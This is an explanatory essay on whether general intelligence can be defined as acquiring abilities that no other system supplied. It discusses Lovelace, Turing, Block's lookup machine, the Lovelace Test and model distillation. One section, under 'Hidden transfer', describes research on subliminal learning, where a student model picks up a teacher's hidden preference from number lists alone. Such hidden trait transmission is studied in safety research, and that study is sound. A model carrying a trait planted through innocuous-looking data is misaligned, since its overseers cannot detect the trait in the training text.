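# Can general intelligence be defined as the capacity to acquire new abilities that no other system supplied?

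## What does the definition say?

General intelligence is the flexibility that lets a mind deal with many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists mostly use the term to compare people. Researchers in artificial intelligence use it to describe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of a human mind, which several companies are trying to build. The term has no agreed definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions of intelligence from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Many of them describe what an intelligent being can do, such as reason, plan or solve problems.

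Another proposal defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire new functional capabilities that were not transferred from other systems. This wording, which can be called "the acquisition definition", has no established author, although its parts come from several. Under this definition, a machine that passed every examination using methods people had already worked out would not yet have shown general intelligence. A child who discovered for herself how to add by counting on her fingers would have shown a little of it.

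### The clauses, one at a time

A capacity is a disposition, so a newborn can have the capacity to acquire abilities before she has acquired any, just as salt is soluble even when dry. Conversely, a craftsman who kept every skill after a brain injury but could never learn another would have lost the capacity despite his long record of acquisition. The record is therefore only ever indirect evidence of the capacity. In *On the Relation of Intelligence to Efficiency*, the American psychologist Lightner Witmer (1915) made the same point about intelligence as he understood it. He wrote that an observer infers intelligence from performance and can no more observe it than feel another person's pain.

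Some authors deny that intelligence is a disposition of the system. David Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, treats the word "intelligent" as a judgement on how a system handles particular situations, not as the name of a context-free property. Klotz has a point, since no mind acquires anything without time, materials and a world to try things out in. But a capacity can depend on conditions, as salt dissolves in water but not in oil. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) includes such conditions in its definition. Building on Legg and Hutter and on François Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in gaining skills, it defines general intelligence as "the capacity to acquire and deploy competencies across any domain of tasks", given enough time and information. The acquisition definition names no conditions, so anyone who applies it has to supply some.

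A system acquires an ability if it lacks the ability at one time and has it later. This rules out anything a creature can do from birth, such as a bee building comb. Researchers call such an ability a prior, a term that covers anything a system has before it meets a task, whether from evolution, design or earlier training. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people must have learned to build skyscrapers and moon rockets, because our distant ancestors never worked with them and so their genes cannot have stored the skill. The page therefore recommends judging how general a mind is by how much it learns rather than how much it knows.

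A functional capability, or "ability" for short, is a lasting power to produce a kind of result across varied cases. A single lucky answer or a stored fact doesn't count. The same page illustrates this with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery and her office, so what she has acquired covers very few cases. Beth studies a map until she knows the layout of the streets. Alice may be quicker on her three routes, but Beth can reach an address she has never visited, avoid the rush hour, or even design the streets of another town.

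The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished two senses of "new". In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?*, Boden (2010) calls an idea psychologically creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who comes up with it, even if others have already had it. It is historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody else has had it before. Her example in *Creativity in a Nutshell* is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the image first, but Boden still credits the girl with imagination. Her one reservation is that an adult might have talked around the subject with the girl and slipped in one or more of the key ideas.

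The acquisition definition requires only psychological novelty, which means that the ability must be new to the system that acquires it. If the definition required historical novelty, a child's intelligence would depend on what strangers had done. A boy who invented a way of multiplying would lose the credit when somebody found the method in an old manuscript. Boden also argues in *Computer Models of Creativity* that the study of creativity has to begin with ideas that are new to their thinker, historic or not, just as anyone who wants to know how Wimbledon champions play must first understand how an ordinary player manages on the municipal courts. Historical novelty is still useful as evidence, because a system cannot have taken an ability from somebody else if nobody else had it.

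On this reading "new" adds very little to "acquire", since a system can only acquire an ability it lacks. The word might still exclude slight variations on an old ability, but that requires a rule for counting abilities. Boden's hesitation over the coached girl concerns the origin of the idea rather than its newness. The clause "that no other system supplied" addresses origin, and it distinguishes the acquisition definition from similar ones.

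### Originary and copied ideas

Under the definition, transfer means gaining an ability from a source that already has it. The source may be a person, another model, a text or a data set. (Machine-learning researchers also use the term "transfer learning", but they mean reusing one's own skill on a new task.) A pupil who learns long division from her teacher gains an ability that is new to her, but it does not count towards her general intelligence because the teacher already had it and passed it on.

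Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives the closest published statement of this idea in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written dialogue with Abram Demski about how soon AGI will arrive. He distinguishes two ways of getting an idea. A thinker may get it "originarily", by being the origin of her own grasp of it, or she may get it some other way, such as by copying. Originary ideas include all novel ideas, as well as ideas that others already know but a person reinvents independently.

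Benson-Tilsen uses the concept of a chair as an example, arguing that children form it largely on their own, rather than mainly copying it from adults, and later connect it with the word "chair". Benson-Tilsen accepts that words also help people think and pass ideas on, but holds that most of a child's learning is originary and that language models and image generators do not learn this way. On this view, the question of whether AGI is on its way is a question about "the ability to originarily gain ideas".

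This is close to the acquisition definition but not the same. Benson-Tilsen writes about ideas, while the definition is about abilities, and a person can have the idea of a somersault without being able to do one. The dialogue also gives no explicit definition, only the property that people should look for when they ask about AGI.

Demski replied that children and language models differ only in degree. He agreed that models get the concept of a chair mostly by copying, but said they can also form some concepts by induction from examples. He cited an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unspecified Python function. The model could sometimes write out the function's code, which had not appeared in the training examples. Benson-Tilsen answered that the model had merely attached a label to mental elements it already had, which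 is like the child learning the word rather than forming the concept. That seems a fair criticism of this experiment, because a model that has read a great deal of Python has probably seen every operation such a function would use. But applied generally, the criticism would also count against people, who build new concepts out of old ones too. The definition would need to specify how much old material a new ability may contain.

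The clause "that no other system supplied" restricts the source of abilities but not the source of information. Someone else made Beth's street map, but it gave her the positions of streets, and she still had to plan her own routes. A child who learns what chairs are for by climbing on them gets a lot of information from the chairs, but they can't supply the concept of a chair because they don't have one.

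To apply the phrase "other systems", we also have to decide where the system being judged ends. A person's skin is usually an adequate boundary, but whether an AI meets the definition can depend on where we draw the line. Developers commonly fix a model's internal settings when training ends. If the system is only the fixed program, it may have learned an enormous amount but have little capacity to acquire anything lasting now, unless it can keep notes. If the system includes the training process, its capacity is far greater.

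### Earlier versions of the idea

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published the views of fourteen leading investigators on what intelligence is. Two psychologists repeated the exercise with twenty-four experts in 1986, according to EBSCO's reference article on intelligence. Herbert Woodrow's 1921 answer was the shortest: "The capacity to acquire capacity." Legg and Hutter, who quote it from a later handbook, list several similar definitions. W. F. Dearborn wrote of the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience". V. A. C. Henmon wrote of "The capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", which counts what a person already knows, so someone who stopped learning altogether would still be partly intelligent. Among AI researchers, Peter Voss described intelligence as the skills needed for "the ability to learn anything". Despite the doubts about context-free capacities,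 Klotz calls general intelligence a "meta-capability" that improves a being's ability to acquire other capabilities.

None of these formulas mentions where the acquired capacities come from. A person who had learned everything from excellent teachers would satisfy Woodrow completely.

Witmer raised the question of origin six years before Woodrow. Suppose that two people practise adding columns of figures. They start with equal speed and accuracy, practise equally often and finish equal, but A has had the best instruction available and B has had none. Witmer saw "some ground" for judging B the more competent, because B used his own intelligence, while A used imitation and memory to take over his teacher's knowledge, which was itself the product of a whole community's intelligence. Witmer was right to be cautious. B's success is evidence of a capacity to acquire skill unaided, but A's success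 with a teacher does not show that A lacks it, since A might have done just as well alone. Likewise, under the acquisition definition, a machine whose present abilities all came from elsewhere might still have the capacity to gain others by itself.

Witmer also anticipated psychological novelty. He defined intelligence as a person's ability to solve "what for him is a new problem", and remarked that a given problem will rarely test the intelligence of someone with a good memory more than once. In *Intelligence?* (1922) he added that a person with specialised intelligence can solve new problems in one field, and that general intelligence grows with the area that ability covers. The acquisition definition leaves out this measure of breadth.

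Without a requirement of breadth, the acquisition definition would admit a program that taught itself to play a single board game. Breadth comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play checkers. According to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, a variant of the algorithms behind AlphaGo, a later program for the game of Go, broke records in chess and also excelled at Atari video games, but it could not have gone to the store for milk. The definition makes sense only if "new functional capabilities" means abilities of many unrelated kinds, and on that reading a system can have more or less general intelligence.

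### How language models get their abilities

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) gives a modern reason to want more than Woodrow's formula. If a definition based on learning doesn't specify what learning requires, a system with broad enough pretraining can satisfy it by only simulating learning. Judging this objection requires a rough understanding of what pretraining is and how it differs from the methods developers combine with it.

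A language model is a program that estimates how a stretch of text will continue, using adjustable settings that often number in the billions. In pretraining, the first stage, the model tries to predict each next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of mostly human writing. After each prediction, the training procedure shifts the settings slightly to make the piece that came next more probable. The model learns a good deal of grammar and chemistry without being taught either directly, because both help with prediction. Demski infers that this method can, at best, bring a model up to whatever people can produce a lot of data for. Benson-Tilsen adds that the data leave out much of what matters. Mathematicians publish their results but seldom record their false starts and discarded ideas, so a model that learns from print sees little of how they reached those results.

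In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts without a correct example to copy, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Sometimes the scores come from human preferences. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. The model is then limited by people's ability to tell a better answer from a worse one, which, as Demski points out, is higher than their ability to write the better one. In mathematics and programming, a computer can replace the human judges by comparing an answer with the known result or running the code. In the version Demski describes, the model writes out long chains of reasoning, and the developers keep those that score well and train the model further on them. Human judgement no longer sets the limit there, although the chains still come from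 a model that first learned to reason by predicting human text.

In distillation, one model, the teacher, supplies the training material for another, the student. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers, the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word, or some other part of the teacher's internal state. Developers often use this method to put much of a large model's skill into a smaller one that costs less to run. It is one of the clearest cases of transfer between machines. But a student may learn an ability that its teacher gained by trial and reward. The two models might then solve exactly the same problems, but only the teacher's success could be evidence of the capacity that the acquisition definition describes.

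## Why should it matter where an ability came from?

If a student model solves exactly the problems that its teacher solves, users won't notice a difference between them. But their successes count differently under the acquisition definition, so its supporters need to explain why an ability's origin matters. They usually start from Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine, a computer that had not yet been built, could not originate anything.

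### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". But she also remarked, in another of the notes, that people might make up formulas, set the engine to work on them and get numbers they would not otherwise have thought of obtaining. The engine could produce new outputs, but only by methods that its users had supplied.

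In the paper that proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in typed conversation, Turing (1950) gave several replies to Lovelace's claim that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. One was that the engine was a universal computer, so it could mimic any other digital machine if it had enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program. If any digital machine can originate things, the engine could have done so too, even though Lovelace had no evidence of it.

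Turing also replied by asking who could be certain that his own original work was not "simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". This is a problem for the exclusion clause, because if everything that grows out of teaching counts as transferred, hardly anyone has an ability of their own. The clause needs a narrower reading, in which an ability counts as transferred only if the teacher already had it. Turing also described how a mind might produce more than other people put into it. He wrote that an idea entering most minds produces on average less than one idea in reply, like a neutron entering an atomic pile that is too small to sustain a reaction, but that in a few minds it leads to a whole theory. He wondered whether a machine could do the same.

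Turing also said that machines often took him by surprise, usually because he had calculated carelessly. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci's *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001) dismissed this reply, arguing that a machine can surprise its user without originating anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* defends Turing. It argues that people originate something nearly every time they talk, because they produce new sentences that suit the occasion, and that a computer might do that too. But a new sentence is only the output of an ability that the speaker has usually had since early childhood. Under the acquisition definition, Bringsjord and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument.

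Turing's most useful answer was his plan for a "child machine". He suggested that programmers write a simple program that learns, and then educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. Part of the education would consist of rewards and punishments, much as in reinforcement learning. Turing noticed that a pupil taught only this way gets very little information, no more than the number of rewards and punishments, so a child learning a poem would have to be punished many times. He therefore wanted the teacher to give orders in a language as well.

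A teacher can convey a complete method in an order, but a reward alone conveys only that something went well, and the pupil has to produce the behaviour before anyone can reward it. An educated child machine might therefore have some abilities that its teachers supplied and others that they did not. This answers Lovelace's objection in principle, since people can order a machine to learn without knowing what it will learn.

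### Ned Block's conversation machine

The American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that contains only what people put there. Its programmers start with every string of sentences that a typist could type in an hour or less. Because English has a finite number of words, the number of such strings is also finite, though immense. A large team goes through them and records on tape every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might base them on what a particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

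A questioner now types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The questioner types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly to anything anyone types, but only by looking up replies its programmers devised. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that "All the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers." If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

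Block's machine could not be built, since by his rough count the tape would need more strings than there are particles in the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Drew McDermott's estimate that a table for fifty exchanges would have about 10<sup>22,278</sup> entries. Block replied that he was targeting the claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly, and that a merely possible counterexample refutes a claim about what intelligence is. Some philosophers reject his verdict that the machine lacks intelligence. The encyclopedia suggests that anything that processes information and behaves so well might deserve some credit. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

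Block's machine is a weaker argument for the exclusion clause than it first appears. In a footnote, Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. It is unintelligent because its processing is very simple, whoever or whatever filled the tape. Even without the exclusion clause, the acquisition definition rejects the machine, as does Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity", because a fixed tape never acquires anything.

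A better case is a variant that Block mentions in passing, in which programmers keep adding to the tape while the machine is running. If they add conversations in French one month and expert legal advice the next, the machine keeps gaining lasting abilities of unrelated kinds. It would seem to satisfy Woodrow's formula, and only the exclusion clause rules it out. Yet the machine gains nothing once the programmers stop, and it never gains an ability that they lack.

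The clause need not exclude every machine just because people build them all. Block argued that if people equip a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a person's intelligence is no less hers because her parents worked hard to produce it. That seems right, and it counts against part of a recent version of Lovelace's complaint. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that AI models carry an "anthropogenic debt" to the people who make them. He lists many human contributions, including the training data, the number of layers in the network, the training task and the prompt, and credits the machine only with adjusting its settings.

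Of the items on that list, training data can contain somebody's method ready for use, but the number of layers cannot, just as the number of cells in a brain cannot contain long division. What remains, the adjustment of settings, is not minor, because it is how a model learns everything it learns in training.

### One answer, several methods

Search engines are a real example of borrowed ability. Benson-Tilsen points out that they brought a huge jump in what computers could do, and that the jump looks even more impressive to someone who ignores where the text comes from. A computer could not write a poem before search engines, but afterwards a few keystrokes could bring up poetry of the standard of Billy Collins, a former US poet laureate. The search engine could only find what people had already written, but an observer who recorded only that computers had gained "capabilities" might have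 predicted that they would soon write new collections.

Roitblat argues that a system can pass a test of problem-solving without having a general method of solving problems, because a narrow trick might be enough. A system with a general method will pass, but inferring the method from the success commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

One of Roitblat's examples is a puzzle about a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off, which leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares? A solver could try every arrangement and find that none works. A cleverer solver would notice that each domino must cover one square of each colour, but the missing corners were the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. A third solver could look up the answer, which is easy to find on the web. All three would correctly answer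 no, but the second could apply the same argument to larger boards, while the first would have to start again.

This shows why we can learn so little about the solver from a single right answer. But the solver who looked up the argument from colours can use it on larger boards just as well as the one who thought of it. So a test can show that a method is general without showing where it came from.

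Tests are still useful despite the fallacy, because evidence can support a conclusion without proving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Turing's test this way. Success in many long conversations with skilled questioners should raise an observer's confidence that a machine is intelligent, and further results could lower it again. Varied questions make it less likely that a machine is relying on a few tricks. But if people already know how to answer all of them, the questions do much less to show whether the machine discovered its answers or copied them, especially since, as Chollet argues, developers can produce skill with enough data.

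### The case for ignoring origins

Many engineers would say that a definition of intelligence should leave out where an ability came from. In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) argue that the definition should mention only a system's inputs and outputs. They take the idea from software engineering, where a "black-box" tester checks a program without seeing inside it, so that knowledge of how it works does not bias the tests. They add that definitions based on human and animal minds need not fit machines, just as a zoologist's definition of swimming is no use for studying submarines.

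There is a lot to be said for this. A patient who gets the right diagnosis from a program is no better off if the program discovered the method by itself, and the victim of an automated fraud loses just as much if the program copied the trick. Origins are also invisible to the user and hard for anyone to trace, since a language model's training text is far too long for a person to read. And people who judge a mind by its past or its workings may only be showing their prejudices. Block himself imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, and who then turn out to think by quite different mechanisms. He agrees that it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. (Ignoring taught skill would have a social cost too, since people learn so much of what they can do from one another.)

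A definition of general intelligence would be hard to defend if it separated two systems that would respond alike to every possible input, because no experiment could detect the difference. The acquisition definition does not separate them. The possible inputs include years of future experience and problems that nobody has solved, so two systems that matched on all of them would have the same capacity to acquire abilities. Two systems that match only on today's tests may differ later, because one keeps learning after its sources run out and the other stops. Where an ability came from does not change what the ability does, but it is evidence about which abilities the system could gain next.

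Sritriratanarak and Garcia treat the system as a black box, but their view is closer to this position than that might suggest. They accept that a lookup table can be extremely skilled at a small enough task without any intelligence, and they count learning as a component of intelligence, alongside knowledge and reasoning. An observer can detect learning from outside by testing a system twice and controlling what reaches it in between. But to tell whether an apparently new ability was there all along, she also needs to know something about the system's past.

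### Copies and Swampman

General intelligence cannot consist in a record of having acquired abilities that no other system supplied, because two systems that learn equally well can have different records. Suppose an AI model has taught itself many things, and its developers duplicate it by copying the file that contains its settings. The copy can do all of these things as soon as it starts up, but it got every one of the abilities from the original. If general intelligence were such a record, the original would have it and the copy would not, even though the copy could learn anything the original could from the same experience. The copy would then become generally intelligent when it made its first discovery, without any change in how it learns.

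The definition avoids this result if "capacity" refers to what a system could acquire from now on. The copy then qualifies immediately, even though its capacity to learn also came from the original. The exclusion clause applies to the abilities a system acquires, not to its capacity to acquire them. Otherwise children would fail too, because they inherit much of their capacity to learn from their parents.

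An ability's history is then evidence of a capacity to learn. The original's discoveries are excellent evidence about the copy, because copying the file preserved whatever did the learning. They would be weaker evidence about a model distilled from the original, because that model could reproduce what the original learned without being able to learn as the original did. Benson-Tilsen shows how a partial history can mislead with the example of a developer who trains a small model on the internal activity of a large one and announces that the small model needed much less data. This leaves out the data used to train the large model. By the same reasoning, the developer could copy the large model's settings and claim that the copy needed no data.

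Some philosophers would consider the history of a whole kind of system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schweizer proposed in 1998 that good conversation should count as a sign of a machine's intelligence only after machines in general have developed languages, written scientific treatises, composed symphonies and invented games. The encyclopedia calls it doubtful that people judge one another's intelligence from such a record. Applied strictly, the condition would also be unfair to the first intelligent machine, because no earlier machines would have built up the required record. A good record should still raise confidence that the next machine of the same design is intelligent.

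Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment "Swampman" describes a being whose abilities came from no source. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home and talks just as Davidson did. Davidson held that it would have no thoughts and mean nothing by its words, because it lacked the history that connects words with things. He may have been right about meaning, but the acquisition definition does not require that kind of history. Swampman had Davidson's abilities from the start, so it did not acquire them and nobody transferred them to it, but it could still learn new ones.

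Swampman and Block's machine, in the version that a cosmic accident produces, both owe everything to chance, and neither has ever learned anything. Yet Swampman could go on to invent a new way of multiplying, and the machine could not. Their histories are alike in every way that matters here, so only their capacities can explain why Swampman would be generally intelligent and the machine would not.

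### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord and colleagues tried to turn Lovelace's remark into a test. They complained that Turing's test had encouraged programmers to build machines that trick people, and they proposed to look instead at how a machine's output relates to what its designer understands. A machine passes their Lovelace Test if it meets three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

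- The machine produces some output.
- The output comes from a process that the machine can repeat, not from a hardware fault.
- The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced the output by appeal to its architecture, its knowledge base and its core functions.

Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that no machine could pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build the machine could also explain its output, given enough time. A machine that learns would also fail, because the designer could work out what data it must have learned from. An objection in the encyclopedia is that the third condition does not specify how detailed the explanation must be. If the designer has to account for every step, any long and complex program will pass,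 but if a rough sketch is enough, people will fail too, since they also take in information, process it and produce a result.

Even if the level of detail were settled, the test would measure how well developers understand their system rather than whether its answers are original. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and developers of language models often cannot explain how a particular answer came about. The answer may still be a passage from a forgotten web page, and the developers' failure to trace it would not make it original.

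In a conversation that Mind Matters (2020) published, Bringsjord agreed that surprising results from deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, do not amount to creativity. He added that engineers plan the learning process so rigidly that it "precludes creativity". But that does not follow, because engineers can plan how a machine will learn without supplying what it learns.

An ability can also be fully explained without having been transferred. A psychologist might watch a child discover how to add on her fingers and account for every step, from the counting she already knew to the shortcut she found. The child would deserve no less credit for that, but she might fail the Lovelace Test simply because psychology had improved. An ability is transferred if the learner took it over from a source that had it, which doesn't depend on what an observer knows or can explain.

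In Riedl's own Lovelace 2.0 Test, which does not involve explanation, a human evaluator asks the machine for a type of work, such as a story, and sets constraints on it. Riedl's example is a love story in which aliens carry off the boy, while the girl and a talking cat save the world. A referee can veto any request that would be unrealistic for an average person to meet. The evaluator adds a constraint in each round until the machine fails, and the machine's score is the average number of rounds it passes across many evaluators.

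A search engine would soon fail, because nobody is likely to have written a story that meets all the constraints. But people have long been able to write stories to order, and a machine may have acquired that ability from them even if the story it produces is new.

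## When is an ability transferred, and when is it new?

People could have helped a machine learn to write love stories in several ways. The machine may have read thousands of their stories, or it may have written its own and learned only which ones readers preferred. In both cases somebody also built it. The exclusion clause therefore needs a rule for how much help makes an ability count as transferred.

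On a strict reading, an ability is transferred if another system contributed anything to it. On a moderate reading, it is transferred only if the learner got it from a source that already had it. On a graded reading, it is transferred to the degree that the source saved the learner work in acquiring it.

### Ways to gain an ability

These readings give different verdicts on the main ways in which an ability can reach a system.

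| How the ability arrives | Strict reading | Moderate reading | Graded reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes or design | Transferred | Transferred only if it works without learning | Depends on how much the system still has to learn |
| Demonstration | Transferred | Transferred if the learner copies the method | Depends on how much of the method the learner can see |
| Distillation | Transferred | Transferred | Almost wholly transferred |
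| Instruction in words | Transferred | Transferred if the words state the method | Depends on how much practice and working-out remain |
| Feedback from an environment | Transferred if anyone designed the environment | Not transferred, unless a judge who has the ability steers the learner to it | Depends on how closely the feedback guides the learner |

Genes supply more of some abilities than of others, and the learner has to acquire the rest. A foal falls a few times soon after birth and then stands, so its genes have supplied nearly all of that ability. People have to learn long division because it isn't in their genes, although they learn it with brains that genes built.

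A demonstration may show a whole method or only its result. Someone who watches a sailor tie a knot slowly sees every step, while someone who sees only the finished knot has to work out how to tie it. Published mathematics mostly presents results without showing how mathematicians found them. This is one reason Benson-Tilsen doubts that language models learn how to make discoveries. The missing steps make the ability harder to acquire, but a model that acquired it anyway would deserve more credit, since it could not simply have copied the method.

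A complete description of a method can still leave the learner a lot to do. A manual may describe every movement of the front crawl, but a reader who has never swum still has to learn it in the water.

Feedback can transfer an ability even though a single reward conveys only that something went well, because the information in many rewards accumulates. A lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs to try at most 40 positions. The lock can't open anything itself, but its clicks reveal the combination its owner chose, one digit at a time. Similarly, a judge who answers yes or no twenty times can pick out one method from more than a million. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is different, because its feedback comes from the rules, which determine who won but contain no strategy.

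The strict reading fails because no ability that a child or a machine gains would count as new. Parents and programmers supply the power to learn, so they contribute to every ability that follows. Swampman, an imagined being formed by chance, would be more likely to satisfy the definition than any real person, because no other system gave him the power to learn.

A supporter of the strict reading could make an exception for the power to learn. But the child who discovers how to add on her fingers also needs an exception, because somebody taught her to count. So does anyone who makes a discovery using a language, a pencil or a library. With all these exceptions, the strict reading becomes the moderate one, in which only help from a source that already had the ability counts against a learner.

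The moderate reading works well for clear cases, but it must class every ability as either new or transferred. Boden's girl, who thought of sleep as knitting up a ravelled sleeve, may have heard one of the key ideas from an adult, or two, or nearly all of them. Any cutoff for when her image stops being her own and counts as borrowed would be arbitrary, so the graded reading is better if someone can say what the degrees measure.

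### Hidden transfer

Every reading assumes that an observer can find out what the source passed on. In Benson-Tilsen's example, the developer who trained a small model on a large one's internal activity did not count the large model's data. Anyone who asked where the activity came from could correct the mistake. In other cases, a person could read all the training data and still miss the transfer.

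Distillation passes on more than the training examples seem to contain. *Subclass Distillation* (2020) describes a 2014 experiment on handwritten digits in which the students learned to recognise 3s even though their training set contained none. For each picture of another digit, the teacher had given a probability, usually small, that it showed a 3, and the students learned enough from these probabilities about what a 3 looks like.

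In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. A language model can pick up another model's tastes from material that has nothing to do with them. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, ran the experiment as follows:

1. They took a language model and gave one copy, the teacher, a standing instruction that it loved cats and thought about them all the time.
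2. They showed the teacher short lists of random numbers and asked it to continue each list with ten more.
3. They threw away every reply that contained anything except numbers and kept 100,000 examples.
4. They trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on these examples. The student never saw the instruction about cats.
5. They asked the student which animal it loved.

The original model named a cat in 8% of its answers, and the students did so in 42%. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a teacher instructed to hate cats. Its students also named cats as the animal they loved, in 39% of their answers. Only one of those three students often named a cat when asked which animal it hated. The numbers mostly transmitted the topic, and the students ended up with the opposite preference to their teacher's. So a trait that differs from anything in its source may be a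 copying error rather than a discovery.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how a student model can pick up a liking for cats from numbers written by a teacher model. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers learns nearly the same shift, which also makes it talk about cats. When the researchers cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, the effect on students almost disappeared. The shift also explains why the teacher and student usually have to be copies of one model, since another model represents cats by a different direction. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when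 the training questions covered a wide range of subjects.

Unlike a liking for cats, reading handwriting is an ability. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated another of the 2025 experiments with a small network that had thirteen outputs. Ten stood for the digits 0 to 9. The other three stood for nothing, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) calls such outputs "ghost" outputs. The teacher learned to read digits with the ten outputs. The student started from the same initial settings and learned only to match the teacher's three ghost outputs on pictures of random noise. Although it never saw a digit during training, it read 55% of digits correctly on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

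All thirteen outputs share the network's inner layers, so learning to read digits had also changed the teacher's ghost outputs. As the student adjusted its own inner layers to match them, it moved slightly towards the teacher's settings for reading. Kitkana and Arora confirmed this by removing any part of each adjustment that would also improve the student's reading. The student then matched the ghost outputs just as well as before but read only 10% of digits correctly.

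In language models the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on a common shortcut, training a small set of added settings instead of the whole model. With the best size of add-on, the share of a student's answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 9% to 50%. The share was only 13% without the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, and the effect vanished when the researchers trained the whole model. The digit experiment did not use the shortcut, so it does not have this weakness. It shows that ruling out transfer requires knowing which system produced the training data as well as what the data contain.

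### Can a consequence of old knowledge be new?

Even an observer who has traced every source may not know what to call new, because a system can combine what its sources gave it into something none of them had. In the dialogue with Benson-Tilsen, Demski describes how far such combinations might reach. The "deductive closure" of human knowledge contains every conclusion that follows from combining things people already know. The "inductive closure" adds whatever a reasoner could surmise by generalising from those conclusions, everything that follows from these generalisations, further generalisations from that, and so on.

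Demski uses the closures to estimate how good language models could become, and thinks a model that reached the deductive closure would answer questions better than any human expert. But the deductive closure would make a poor boundary between old and new abilities. Mathematicians have known the axioms of arithmetic since the nineteenth century, and every theorem that follows from them lies in the closure, whether or not anyone has proved it. If everything in the closure counted as transferred, a mathematician who learned to prove such theorems after years of failure would have gained no new ability.

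Demski also describes the opposite mistake, which is to treat only what people have written down as human knowledge. A calculator would then count as creative whenever it multiplied two numbers that nobody had multiplied before. The acquisition definition avoids this mistake because the product is a new output of an ability that the calculator's designers built in.

Demski cites the Python function experiment in "Connecting the Dots" (Treutlein et al., 2024) as evidence that models can get into the inductive closure. Deduction could not have produced the function's code, because many functions agree on any finite list of inputs and outputs. Demski compared Benson-Tilsen's reply, that the model had only attached a label, to "god of the gaps" arguments, which find God in whatever science has not yet explained. A critic can always reserve the word "creative" for whatever machines can't do yet.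 Benson-Tilsen granted that a trained language model has a tiny amount of fluid intelligence, the kind that people use on unfamiliar problems. The two therefore disagree about how much of it models have, and they have no agreed unit for measuring it.

### Why information is the wrong measure

Information theory might supply a unit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints *x* and then stops. A million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a high complexity, because no program that prints it can be much shorter than the record itself.

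Now suppose that a deterministic process *f* turns *x* into *f*(*x*). Then

*K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*,

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *x*. To see why, take the shortest program for *x* and the shortest program for *f*, and add a few instructions that feed the result of one into the other. The combined program prints *f*(*x*), so the shortest program for *f*(*x*) can't be any longer. This applies to abilities as well as answers, because a trained model is a file, and a file is a string. Nothing that a deterministic machine works out or learns can contain much more information than its program and its input.

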